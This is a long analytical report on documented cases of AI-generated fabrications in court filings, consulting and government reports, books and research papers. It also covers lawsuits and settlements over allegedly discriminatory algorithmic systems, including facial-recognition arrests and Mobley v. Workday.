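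Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* is the fullest analysis of the lawyers involved. She took the American cases in Charlotin's database from June 2023 to early October 2025, removed three misfiled or duplicate entries, and read the court orders in the remaining 114 to identify the lawyers and their firms. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved tools from Westlaw, a legal research company.

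The figures do not show that small firms are more careless or that ChatGPT is the worst tool. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so most lawyers caught making any kind of mistake will come from them. To show that they err more often, she would need to know how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file. ChatGPT could lead simply because more lawyers use it. Small firms may still be at higher risk, since they have fewer people to check a draft and less money for research subscriptions, whose price Feldman blamed for his errors.

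Large institutions have since had cases too. Blaze News reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of them clerical. Pfefferkorn found no American prosecutors in the period she studied, but the January entries include one from California. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to consult a chatbot.

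### Does a growing count mean a growing risk?

A backlog of older rulings and much wider use of AI explain part of the rise from 116 to 2,334 cases in 18 months, so the risk did not necessarily rise twentyfold. Charlotin began in 2025 with two years of older rulings still to find, and adding them accounts for some of the early growth. If use of AI doubles and the error rate stays the same, the number of bad filings also doubles. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

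Checking has probably increased too. Judges now know what an invented citation looks like, and software can check a whole brief at once. MacMull's fee award gives opponents a reason to check citations, because Failla rejected the argument that MacMull's investigation had been unnecessary. Each of these changes would raise the count even if lawyers and litigants filed no more fabrications than before.

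The latest figures suggest a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes this largely to better models and tools. He may be right, but some of the fall is probably due to delays in adding rulings to the list. The total rose by 879 between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the ruling, courts issued only about 700 of those rulings in that period, so roughly 180 were older rulings he had not found by May. A similar backlog today could account for most of the apparent fall since the spring. Rulings also come well after the filings, by almost eight months in Flycatcher, so even a complete count for this autumn would partly reflect briefs from early in the year.

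Even a flat count would be mildly good news, because more people are using AI and there would be fewer caught fabrications per use. Lee is less encouraged. He knew of two or three British cases when he wrote about his first in February 2025, and he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

Nobody knows how many fabrications go unnoticed. In 2025 Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more", because courts and parties find the subject embarrassing. Opposing lawyers also miss them. The government's lawyers did not notice the two fake cases in Dec, and the judges said this gave them pause. In Nuvola v. Wright, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, as the ABA Journal reports, and objected to being the last line of defence. When both sides represent themselves, the court may be the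 only one able to catch fabrications.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, gives a rough rate of one documented hallucination for every 41,000 American cases, based on about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. This suggests that the burden on the court system is small relative to its caseload, which fits Charlotin's view that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". But the rate gives little idea of the risk to someone who files an AI-written brief, because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the count of hallucinations misses fabrications that went unnoticed. Estimating that risk would require the number of filings written with AI, both checked and unchecked, which no court collects.

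### Failures of lawyers or of AI?

Judges tend to blame the lawyers. Failla wrote that Feldman had knowingly relied on flawed research methods, refused to verify the results and would not be candid about it. She did not object to the use of AI itself. The judges in Dec were concerned with "trained lawyers failing to check the accuracy of legal citations", regardless of AI's future in litigation. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000. A clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft, and the lawyer had asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to correct them, then filed the result without reading it.

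This is a sound rule for assigning blame. A lawyer who signs a brief promises that someone has checked the law in it, and can keep that promise by reading the cases. But the judges in these rulings decide who must answer for an error, not what caused it. Feldman, like Schwartz in the Mata case, probably would not have made up the decisions himself. In these cases, the court would not have seen a false decision unless the software had produced it and a person had let it through.

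Blaming lawyers also leaves out most of the people in the database. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no research subscription and no training in reading precedents. Pfefferkorn puts part of the responsibility on companies that oversell their tools, including specialised legal tools, which have also fabricated content in controlled tests. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee describes causes among lawyers that range from honest misunderstanding and poor supervision to, at worst, a deliberate attempt to mislead.

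Software can take over some of the checking. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by the Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, raises the possibility of doing this for courts. Testing whether a case exists is easy, but testing whether it supports the argument is harder. Blaze News counted about 750 misrepresentations of case law in Charlotin's database, alongside about 1,500 fabrications. The judges in LNU v. Blanche wrote that confirming that citations are real and roughly on point is not enough, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

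### Fabrications in judges' own orders

A false citation in a brief does the most damage if the judge adopts it. By July 2025, an American trial judge had issued an order based on fake cases. An appeals court stopped the order, and Charlotin's database records a $2,500 penalty. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist whom Willison quotes, had expected something like this to happen once a busy judge signed one side's draft order without checking the citations. A judge could make that mistake without using AI.

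The database attributes one fabrication in India to a judge. The entry, dated January 2026, concerns a case before the High Court of Andhra Pradesh. It lists four invented decisions and no sanction, and does not identify the tool used.

Cases like these are rare in the database, but they are harder to catch. Opponents and judges have reason to check a brief, whereas an order usually gets a second look only if the losing side appeals. An appeal costs money and requires someone to suspect that the authorities the judge cited are not real.

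## Fabrications in customer service, official reports, news and research

Outside the courts, no opposing lawyer checks the sources, so a fabrication usually comes to light only when a customer complains or an academic finds herself cited for a book she never wrote. The best-documented cases ended in a ruling, refund, correction or retraction, so there is little doubt that an error occurred, but it is often less clear that AI caused it.

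### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the discount within a week and spent the next three months arguing about it by email. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

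In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the small claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through the link, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.

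He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. (His figures contain two addition errors, which left Moffatt $20 short.)

The case is a doubtful example of a language model making things up. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot may have repeated an incorrect rule that an employee had written into its script, rather than fabricating one. The ruling is better evidence about a company's responsibility for what it tells customers, since Rivers's reasoning applies equally to a script, a language model and an ordinary web page.

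### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Much more is known about AI's role in the Deloitte case, because the firm described it in writing. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, a trade publication. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and on 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found.

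Emails later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include that list. Deloitte had cited two books it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, although she had published blog posts with similar titles. An article credited to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. Deloitte also got the title of a real article by Terry Carney wrong and cited it to support a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that Deloitte had also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

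Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. Shortly before submitting the report, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that runs on OpenAI's models, to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format draft citations. For the citations, they provided the full list of sources and a style guide. If this account is right, the tools invented works even though they had the source list and nobody had asked them to do any research. Crawford's blog posts may have been on that list, and a tool told to "complete" the citations may have turned them into books.

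According to the letter, staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm also told the finance department that its client knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this. She wrote that her department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, but that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI had caused the citation errors.

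Rishniw demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The department later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract price. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* puts the refund at $290,000, but that is roughly what the whole contract cost in US dollars.

Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings. This may be true of the findings on the code, which probably did not rely on Crawford's supposed books. But if Deloitte could remove a source from five pages without changing any conclusion, that source was not supporting much. The first round of corrections also missed some errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) includes a note that a further corrected version replaced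 the September one on 3 February 2026.

A similar case followed in Canada. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), published in Fortune, describes a Deloitte report on the shortage of doctors and nurses in Newfoundland and Labrador that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report.

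### Documents that governments wrote themselves

In May 2025, the Trump administration released its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. According to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026), The Washington Post found that several of the cited studies did not exist and that at least 21 links among the 522 footnotes led to dead pages. Dead links are weak evidence of fabrication, because real web pages also disappear. The Post found better evidence in some of the web addresses, which contained the text "oaicite", often a trace of ChatGPT. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", and a revised version appeared within hours, according to iAfrica. The report was meant to be a broad assessment of the evidence on children's health, so readers had particular reason to expect real sources.

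In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had led work on the MAHA report, announced new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and cancelled 53 of the 66 active grants, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*. The rules favoured abstinence and "body literacy", which includes teaching teenagers about fertility. Several counties and health organisations sued, and an expert witness checked the seven articles that HHS had cited. 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva*, a Croatian report on the ruling, says two appeared to be invented and three were real papers credited to the wrong journals.

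Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the rules on 19 August. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes his opinion, which calls such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". As 24sata points out, Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI, despite that headline. People also cite real papers under the wrong journals, so the suspicion of AI use rests mainly on the two articles that seem not to exist.

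This case involves the most money of the recent government cases, but the invented articles probably did not cause the cuts. The administration had its own reasons for preferring abstinence programmes and would very likely have cancelled the grants even without them. The invented articles made the rules harder to defend in court, although Cooper also faulted HHS for not explaining why it wanted only abstinence strategies. His order pauses the new rules while the case continues but does not restore the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million.

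South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on artificial intelligence, published for public comment in April 2026, after the news site News24 found that at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* reports that editors of the journals named in the references confirmed they had never published the articles. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he called it "a major embarrassment". The draft had no legal force yet, so the main consequences were delay and a loss of credibility.

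The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports cited sources hallucinated by AI. German researchers had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, according to iAfrica.

In Scotland, Brodie Runciman, who trains teachers at the University of Edinburgh, found about 20 apparently fabricated references in papers that the national schools agency had prepared for a curriculum reform. One paper also claimed that more than 200,000 pupils had studied Higher PE, although fewer than 150,000 pupils in Scotland sat any of the main qualifications that summer. The agency corrected the papers and added a note that AI had edited the text. Runciman suspects that AI wrote much of it. These details come from *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error*, an article on the aggregator HeadTopics, and warrant some caution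 because the article treats 2025 as a future year.

### Quotations in books and news

The writer Steven Rosenbaum published a book called *The Future of Truth* and then discovered that 26 of its quotations were false. In his essay *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) attributes the false quotations to AI and says the manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. The editing may have missed them because an editor can improve the sentences around a quotation without checking whether anyone said it. Peter LoDuca made the same mistake when he read the Mata brief only for style.

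The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of such failures at newspapers. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) includes mishaps at outlets as different as the Mississippi Free Press and The New York Times. Large newsrooms have these failures too, but how often they occur cannot be determined from this or other lists of incidents.

### Missing checks and evidence of AI use

| Case | What went wrong with checking | Evidence that AI was involved |
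|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own website | Airline never disclosed the type of chatbot |
| Deloitte, Australia | Staff reviewed the AI's output but missed errors | Admitted |
| MAHA report | Nonexistent studies survived until publication | Inferred, partly from traces in web addresses |
| HHS grant rules | Two apparently invented articles reached official notices | Inferred from the errors |
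| South African AI policy | Department missed the references before public comment | Minister's "most plausible explanation" |
| ENISA | Incorrect footnotes survived until publication | Admitted |
| Scottish curriculum papers | Agency corrected them after an outsider's warning | Editing admitted, invention of sources inferred |
| Rosenbaum's book | Five rounds of editing missed the quotations | Admitted by the author |

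As with court citations, a quick search would have exposed most of the invented works, though not the misuse of a real article like Carney's. In some of these cases, several people must have seen the document before publication, and each probably assumed that someone else had checked the references.

An admission is usually the best evidence of AI use, because the institution can look up what its staff typed into the software. But institutions also have an interest in how they describe that use. Saying that software mangled the footnotes is less damaging than admitting that staff cited books none of them had opened, and both could be true of the same report. In the Scottish dispute, for example, the agency admits to using AI for editing, while its critic thinks AI supplied the evidence.

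### Invented references in research papers

Academic journals have editors and expert reviewers, so they should be among the publications most likely to catch a false reference. Researchers have counted the errors in journals on a larger scale than in government reports or news.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched two large databases for each cited title and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

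Some real references fail such a search because they contain a formatting error or come from an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the unmatched rate before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a preprint site for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.39% on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing. It was 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there would be 146,932 hallucinated citations in the whole of 2025 if the trends up to August continued.

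*Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and co-authors (2026), gives much lower figures. It reports 4,046 individual references whose titles matched no existing publication, out of 97.1 million in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to The Decoder. Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for the same archive in August 2025 alone, about twice the letter's count for all 38 months.

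The difference probably comes mostly from the methods. The Lancet team counted only references it could individually classify as fabricated, so it may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers anything that raised the rate of unmatched references after 2022, which could include authors citing more obscure sources.

The number of references counted as fabricated can depend heavily on the standard of proof. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as fabricated, about 6%, in a conservative manual check. Unconfirmed flags, including those from companies that sell detection software, are therefore best treated as leads. The same is true of ABP Live's report, attributed to the journal Nature, that over 2.5% of papers published in 2025 contained at least one "potentially" hallucinated citation.

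The counts agree much better on the direction of change, which is upward. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the Lancet team's finding that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that the same team found a smaller rise in science, engineering and computing papers, from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. At one computing-education conference, confirmed fabrications rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

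Specialists in language models also publish papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent conference.

This evidence doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues note that fabricated references can come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. But the timing is hard to explain without AI. Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated references in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, though the correlation was moderate (0.44). The steepest rise began only in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, and they suggest the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI tools that search the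 web and assemble citations automatically.

Most of the affected papers on arXiv and in PubMed Central are not obviously worthless. The number of papers with a few unmatched references grew much faster than the number with half or more unmatched, which suggests that authors took lists of mostly real references from a model without checking every entry. Authors who cited nonexistent works had on average published much less before 2023 than comparable authors, so they were probably less likely to notice an unfamiliar title.

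Invented references often name real researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could match a supposed author to a real person, that person had 69% more publications than authors named in comparable genuine references. Prominent academics may therefore get credit for papers they never wrote. This is mostly a nuisance to them, but it takes credit from the people who did the relevant work. A paper in a pharmaceutical journal cited a nonexistent article by Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers. The paper criticised websites where readers report errors in published research, and its last author was the journal's editor-in-chief, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025).

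Penalties for fabricated references vary widely. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that researchers at a South Korean institute voluntarily withdrew a paper on an AI agent after 11 of its references were found to be invented. A government-funded study of China's space industry had errors in 17 of about 40 references, and its author was banned from publishing for three years. In most cases there is no penalty, because nobody notices. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of nonexistent citations in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check references. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

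In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Better search tools could make that true of new papers, but the Lancet team's counts end in early 2026, too soon to test it. Hallucinated references already in print will remain unless journals go back and check them.

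## Lawsuits, settlements and enforcement over discriminatory systems

Discrimination by software is harder to prove than an invented citation, which anyone can look up. A person rejected by software for a job or a flat sees only the refusal, and usually needs data on thousands of other applicants to show that it was discriminatory. The company holds that data and can settle before having to explain it. No court has ruled after a trial that any of the American systems described here discriminated. The errors in the facial-recognition arrests are beyond dispute, but nobody proved that race caused them. The cases against Meta and Workday rest on allegations, and several other companies paid to settle claims without admitting discrimination.

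### Possible matches treated as identifications

Facial-recognition software compares an image with a database of photographs and ranks the faces that look most similar. The person in the image may not be in the database, so the top result may be only a lookalike.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had returned his old driving-licence photo in a search based on a still from the shop's security video. Police put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams. Her choice did not independently confirm the match, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing the line-up with the video was likely to pick him for the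 same reason. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case.

In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial-recognition result or on a line-up that directly followed one. His lawyers argued that the technology is less reliable for black faces. Controlled tests of many algorithms support that, but a single wrong match is not enough to show that race caused the error. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial-recognition matches, and that 15 police departments had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The count of wrongful arrests is a minimum because police often don't disclose that they used the software.

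Shop staff made the same mistake at Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid had used cameras to compare customers with a database of suspected shoplifters and had sent alerts to employees' phones. Employees then followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In less than a week, the system sent more than 900 alerts for one supposed shoplifter in over 130 stores across the country. No single person could have set them all off, but each store saw only its own alerts.

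The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system was more likely to produce false alerts in areas where black or Asian residents were the largest group. It brought the case as one of unfair business practice, which did not require proof of discrimination. It faulted Rite Aid for using poor images, barely training staff and not testing the system's accuracy. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security.

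### Settlements without an admission

The iTutorGroup case, which settled for $365,000, was legally the simplest. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed an age cut-off for applicants. This was a claim of disparate treatment under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over, so the EEOC did not need statistics about how other applicants had fared.

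Louis v. SafeRent concerned disparate impact, which is harder to prove. SafeRent sold landlords a score that predicted how well an applicant would do as a tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of the rent. According to the lawsuit, the score relied on credit history and other debts but ignored the voucher, so it treated her as if she had to pay the whole rent herself. The claim under the Fair Housing Act was based on the fact that Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to hold vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores.

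SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the court let the main housing claims against the company go ahead. The Associated Press reported that the building's management company had told Louis it could not override the screening result, which suggests that the score effectively decided her application. SafeRent settled in 2024 for over $2.2 million without admitting fault. For five years, it may not give landlords a score for voucher holders unless outside experts have validated the score.

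In 2025, the student-loan company Earnest reached a settlement with Massachusetts over its underwriting software. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, and that this put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The variable penalised applicants for defaults by other people from the same college, and could have worked as a proxy for race. Earnest also allegedly had a fixed rule that rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. The company paid $2.5 million and agreed to test its models for unfair effects. Removing the college variable might not be enough if other variables in the model carry similar information.

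In 2026 the US Justice Department settled with a company over AI-written job advertisements that excluded American workers. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to choose staff by citizenship status, so this was again a case of disparate treatment. The software only wrote the text, and the employer remained responsible for publishing it. The employer is liable whether the exclusion came from the model or from the instructions someone typed into it, and only the text of those instructions could show which it was.

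These settlements show what an agency or group of plaintiffs alleged and what the other side agreed to pay to end the case, but they reveal little about how the systems worked. A company can settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, or a strong one to keep its code and internal emails private. The sum also depends on the number of people affected, what the company can afford and the lawyers' fees. SafeRent's payment, for example, doesn't show how many voucher holders would have got a flat with a better score. If a company agrees to stop using a score, the parties also no longer need to find out exactly what was wrong with it.

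### Advertisement delivery at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets advertisers choose a broad audience for an advertisement. It then uses machine-learning models to select who in that audience sees it, based partly on who seems likely to respond. This selection can be skewed by race even if the advertiser asked to reach everyone over 18.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, DC, sued Meta in February 2025 over college advertisements, under the District of Columbia's human rights and consumer protection laws. It alleged that Meta disproportionately showed ads for for-profit colleges to black users and ads for public universities to white users. For-profit colleges often cost more and have worse results, so the alleged harm is that black users hear less about better options. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025, which means only that the allegations,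 if true, could amount to a violation.

Academic researchers had found a similar skew by buying pairs of college advertisements and comparing who saw them. Such a test can detect unequal delivery without access to Meta's code, but it cannot measure how many people chose a worse college as a result.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be the employer's agent?

The largest legal test of hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the case as the first broad challenge to such software.

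Judge Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, summarised the allegations of Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job whose requirements allegedly matched his existing contract work for the same company. His CV listed Morehouse, a historically black college, and the year he graduated, so software could infer his race and approximate age. He also alleged that some employers required personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse.

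Workday replied that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency, so the discrimination laws did not apply to it. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday found workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers give it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The complaint alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which went beyond applying the employers' own criteria "in a rote way". By that logic, a vendor whose software only applied an employer's age limit would be harder to sue.

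Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers didn't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

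The judge dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, which left the disparate impact claim. She did not decide whether Workday was in fact an agent, because at that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

### The collective action and the rulings of 2026

Under the ADEA, people can join another person's lawsuit if their situations are similar enough, but they must first know about it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (16 May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

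Workday also argued that nobody belonged in the group, because its software did not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with a job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She did not need to find that these ratings disadvantaged older people, because the standard at this step is little more than plausibility and the only consequence is that people receive a notice. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

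On 6 March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. She dismissed the claims under California law because the plaintiffs had not linked them to the state. She also dismissed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have discriminated against her. She let the plaintiffs try again on the dismissed claims.

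They succeeded in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the California claims survived, even where the applicant and employer were both in another state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Hughes's claim survived because the new complaint described possible proxies for illness, such as medical leave and gaps consistent with treatment. After the March ruling, the employment lawyer Bussing had doubted in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that screening software could detect cancer or asthma. But the software would not have to identify either disease if it marked people down for career gaps caused by treatment. The plaintiffs did not have permission to add a new claim about Asian Americans or a theory that Workday was liable for using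 the tools on its own applicants, so Lin threw out both.

Some coverage overstated what these rulings decided. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that a judge had approved a class action, but the plaintiffs did not apply for one until 14 September. If Lin approves it, the race, sex, age and disability claims could cover everyone in the proposed groups without each person having to join.

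### The numbers behind the class action

A Workday witness cited by the plaintiffs testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with average chances each time would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of 100 rejections in a row. So many people apply that some will have runs like Mobley's without any discrimination, particularly since someone who does badly in one application will often do badly in the next. His record is a good reason to look at the software, but it is little help in predicting what an investigation would find.

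The plaintiffs' statistical expert has stronger evidence. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by Duane Morris, a law firm that follows the case, Adam Brown reports that rejection rates differed from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for black applicants and more than 15 for women. Courts often treat a difference of two or three standard deviations as enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

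However, the number of standard deviations depends on how many people applied as well as on the size of the gap. If two groups each sent in a million applications and about 92% were rejected, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points between their rejection rates would amount to 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 applications from each group, it would take a difference of about seven points. The smaller gap could still mean that thousands of people miss out on an offer, but an individual applicant would hardly notice it.

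Interpreting the figures also requires comparing equally qualified people who applied for similar jobs. Otherwise, a gap in rejection rates could come from the software, recruiters, or differences in which jobs people apply for. The plaintiffs cite rejections that arrived at night or within hours as a sign that no person was involved. That is plausible, but an employer's fixed rule, such as a required licence or minimum years of experience, can also reject someone at 1 a.m. without AI.

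### Workday's defence and what remains unproven

Workday denies that its tools discriminate or make hiring decisions. It told Fortune (2025) that they compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer wants, and that they are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". That would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it is a poor answer to a claim of disparate impact, which does not require intent to discriminate.

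Workday's factual arguments are more damaging to the plaintiffs. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account of the two filings on a little-known news site, quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday argues that two companies built the features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on and configure them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* also reports Workday's claim that most customers have never used the feature that compares skills.

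Workday says the plaintiffs' own declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, these features could not have caused any rejections at more than four in five of those employers, and many of the 15,000 people in the age group may never have received a score. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both kinds of employer. This point is weaker, since most applications fail whether or not the features are on. A useful comparison would be whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on.

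The plaintiffs do not seem to have made that comparison. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data the company had handed over did not include applicants' ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the other disparities. The plaintiffs therefore appear to have no statistics for the only group that Lin has provisionally approved. This is Workday's account, and the lack of age statistics reflects the available records at least as much as the strength of the claim.

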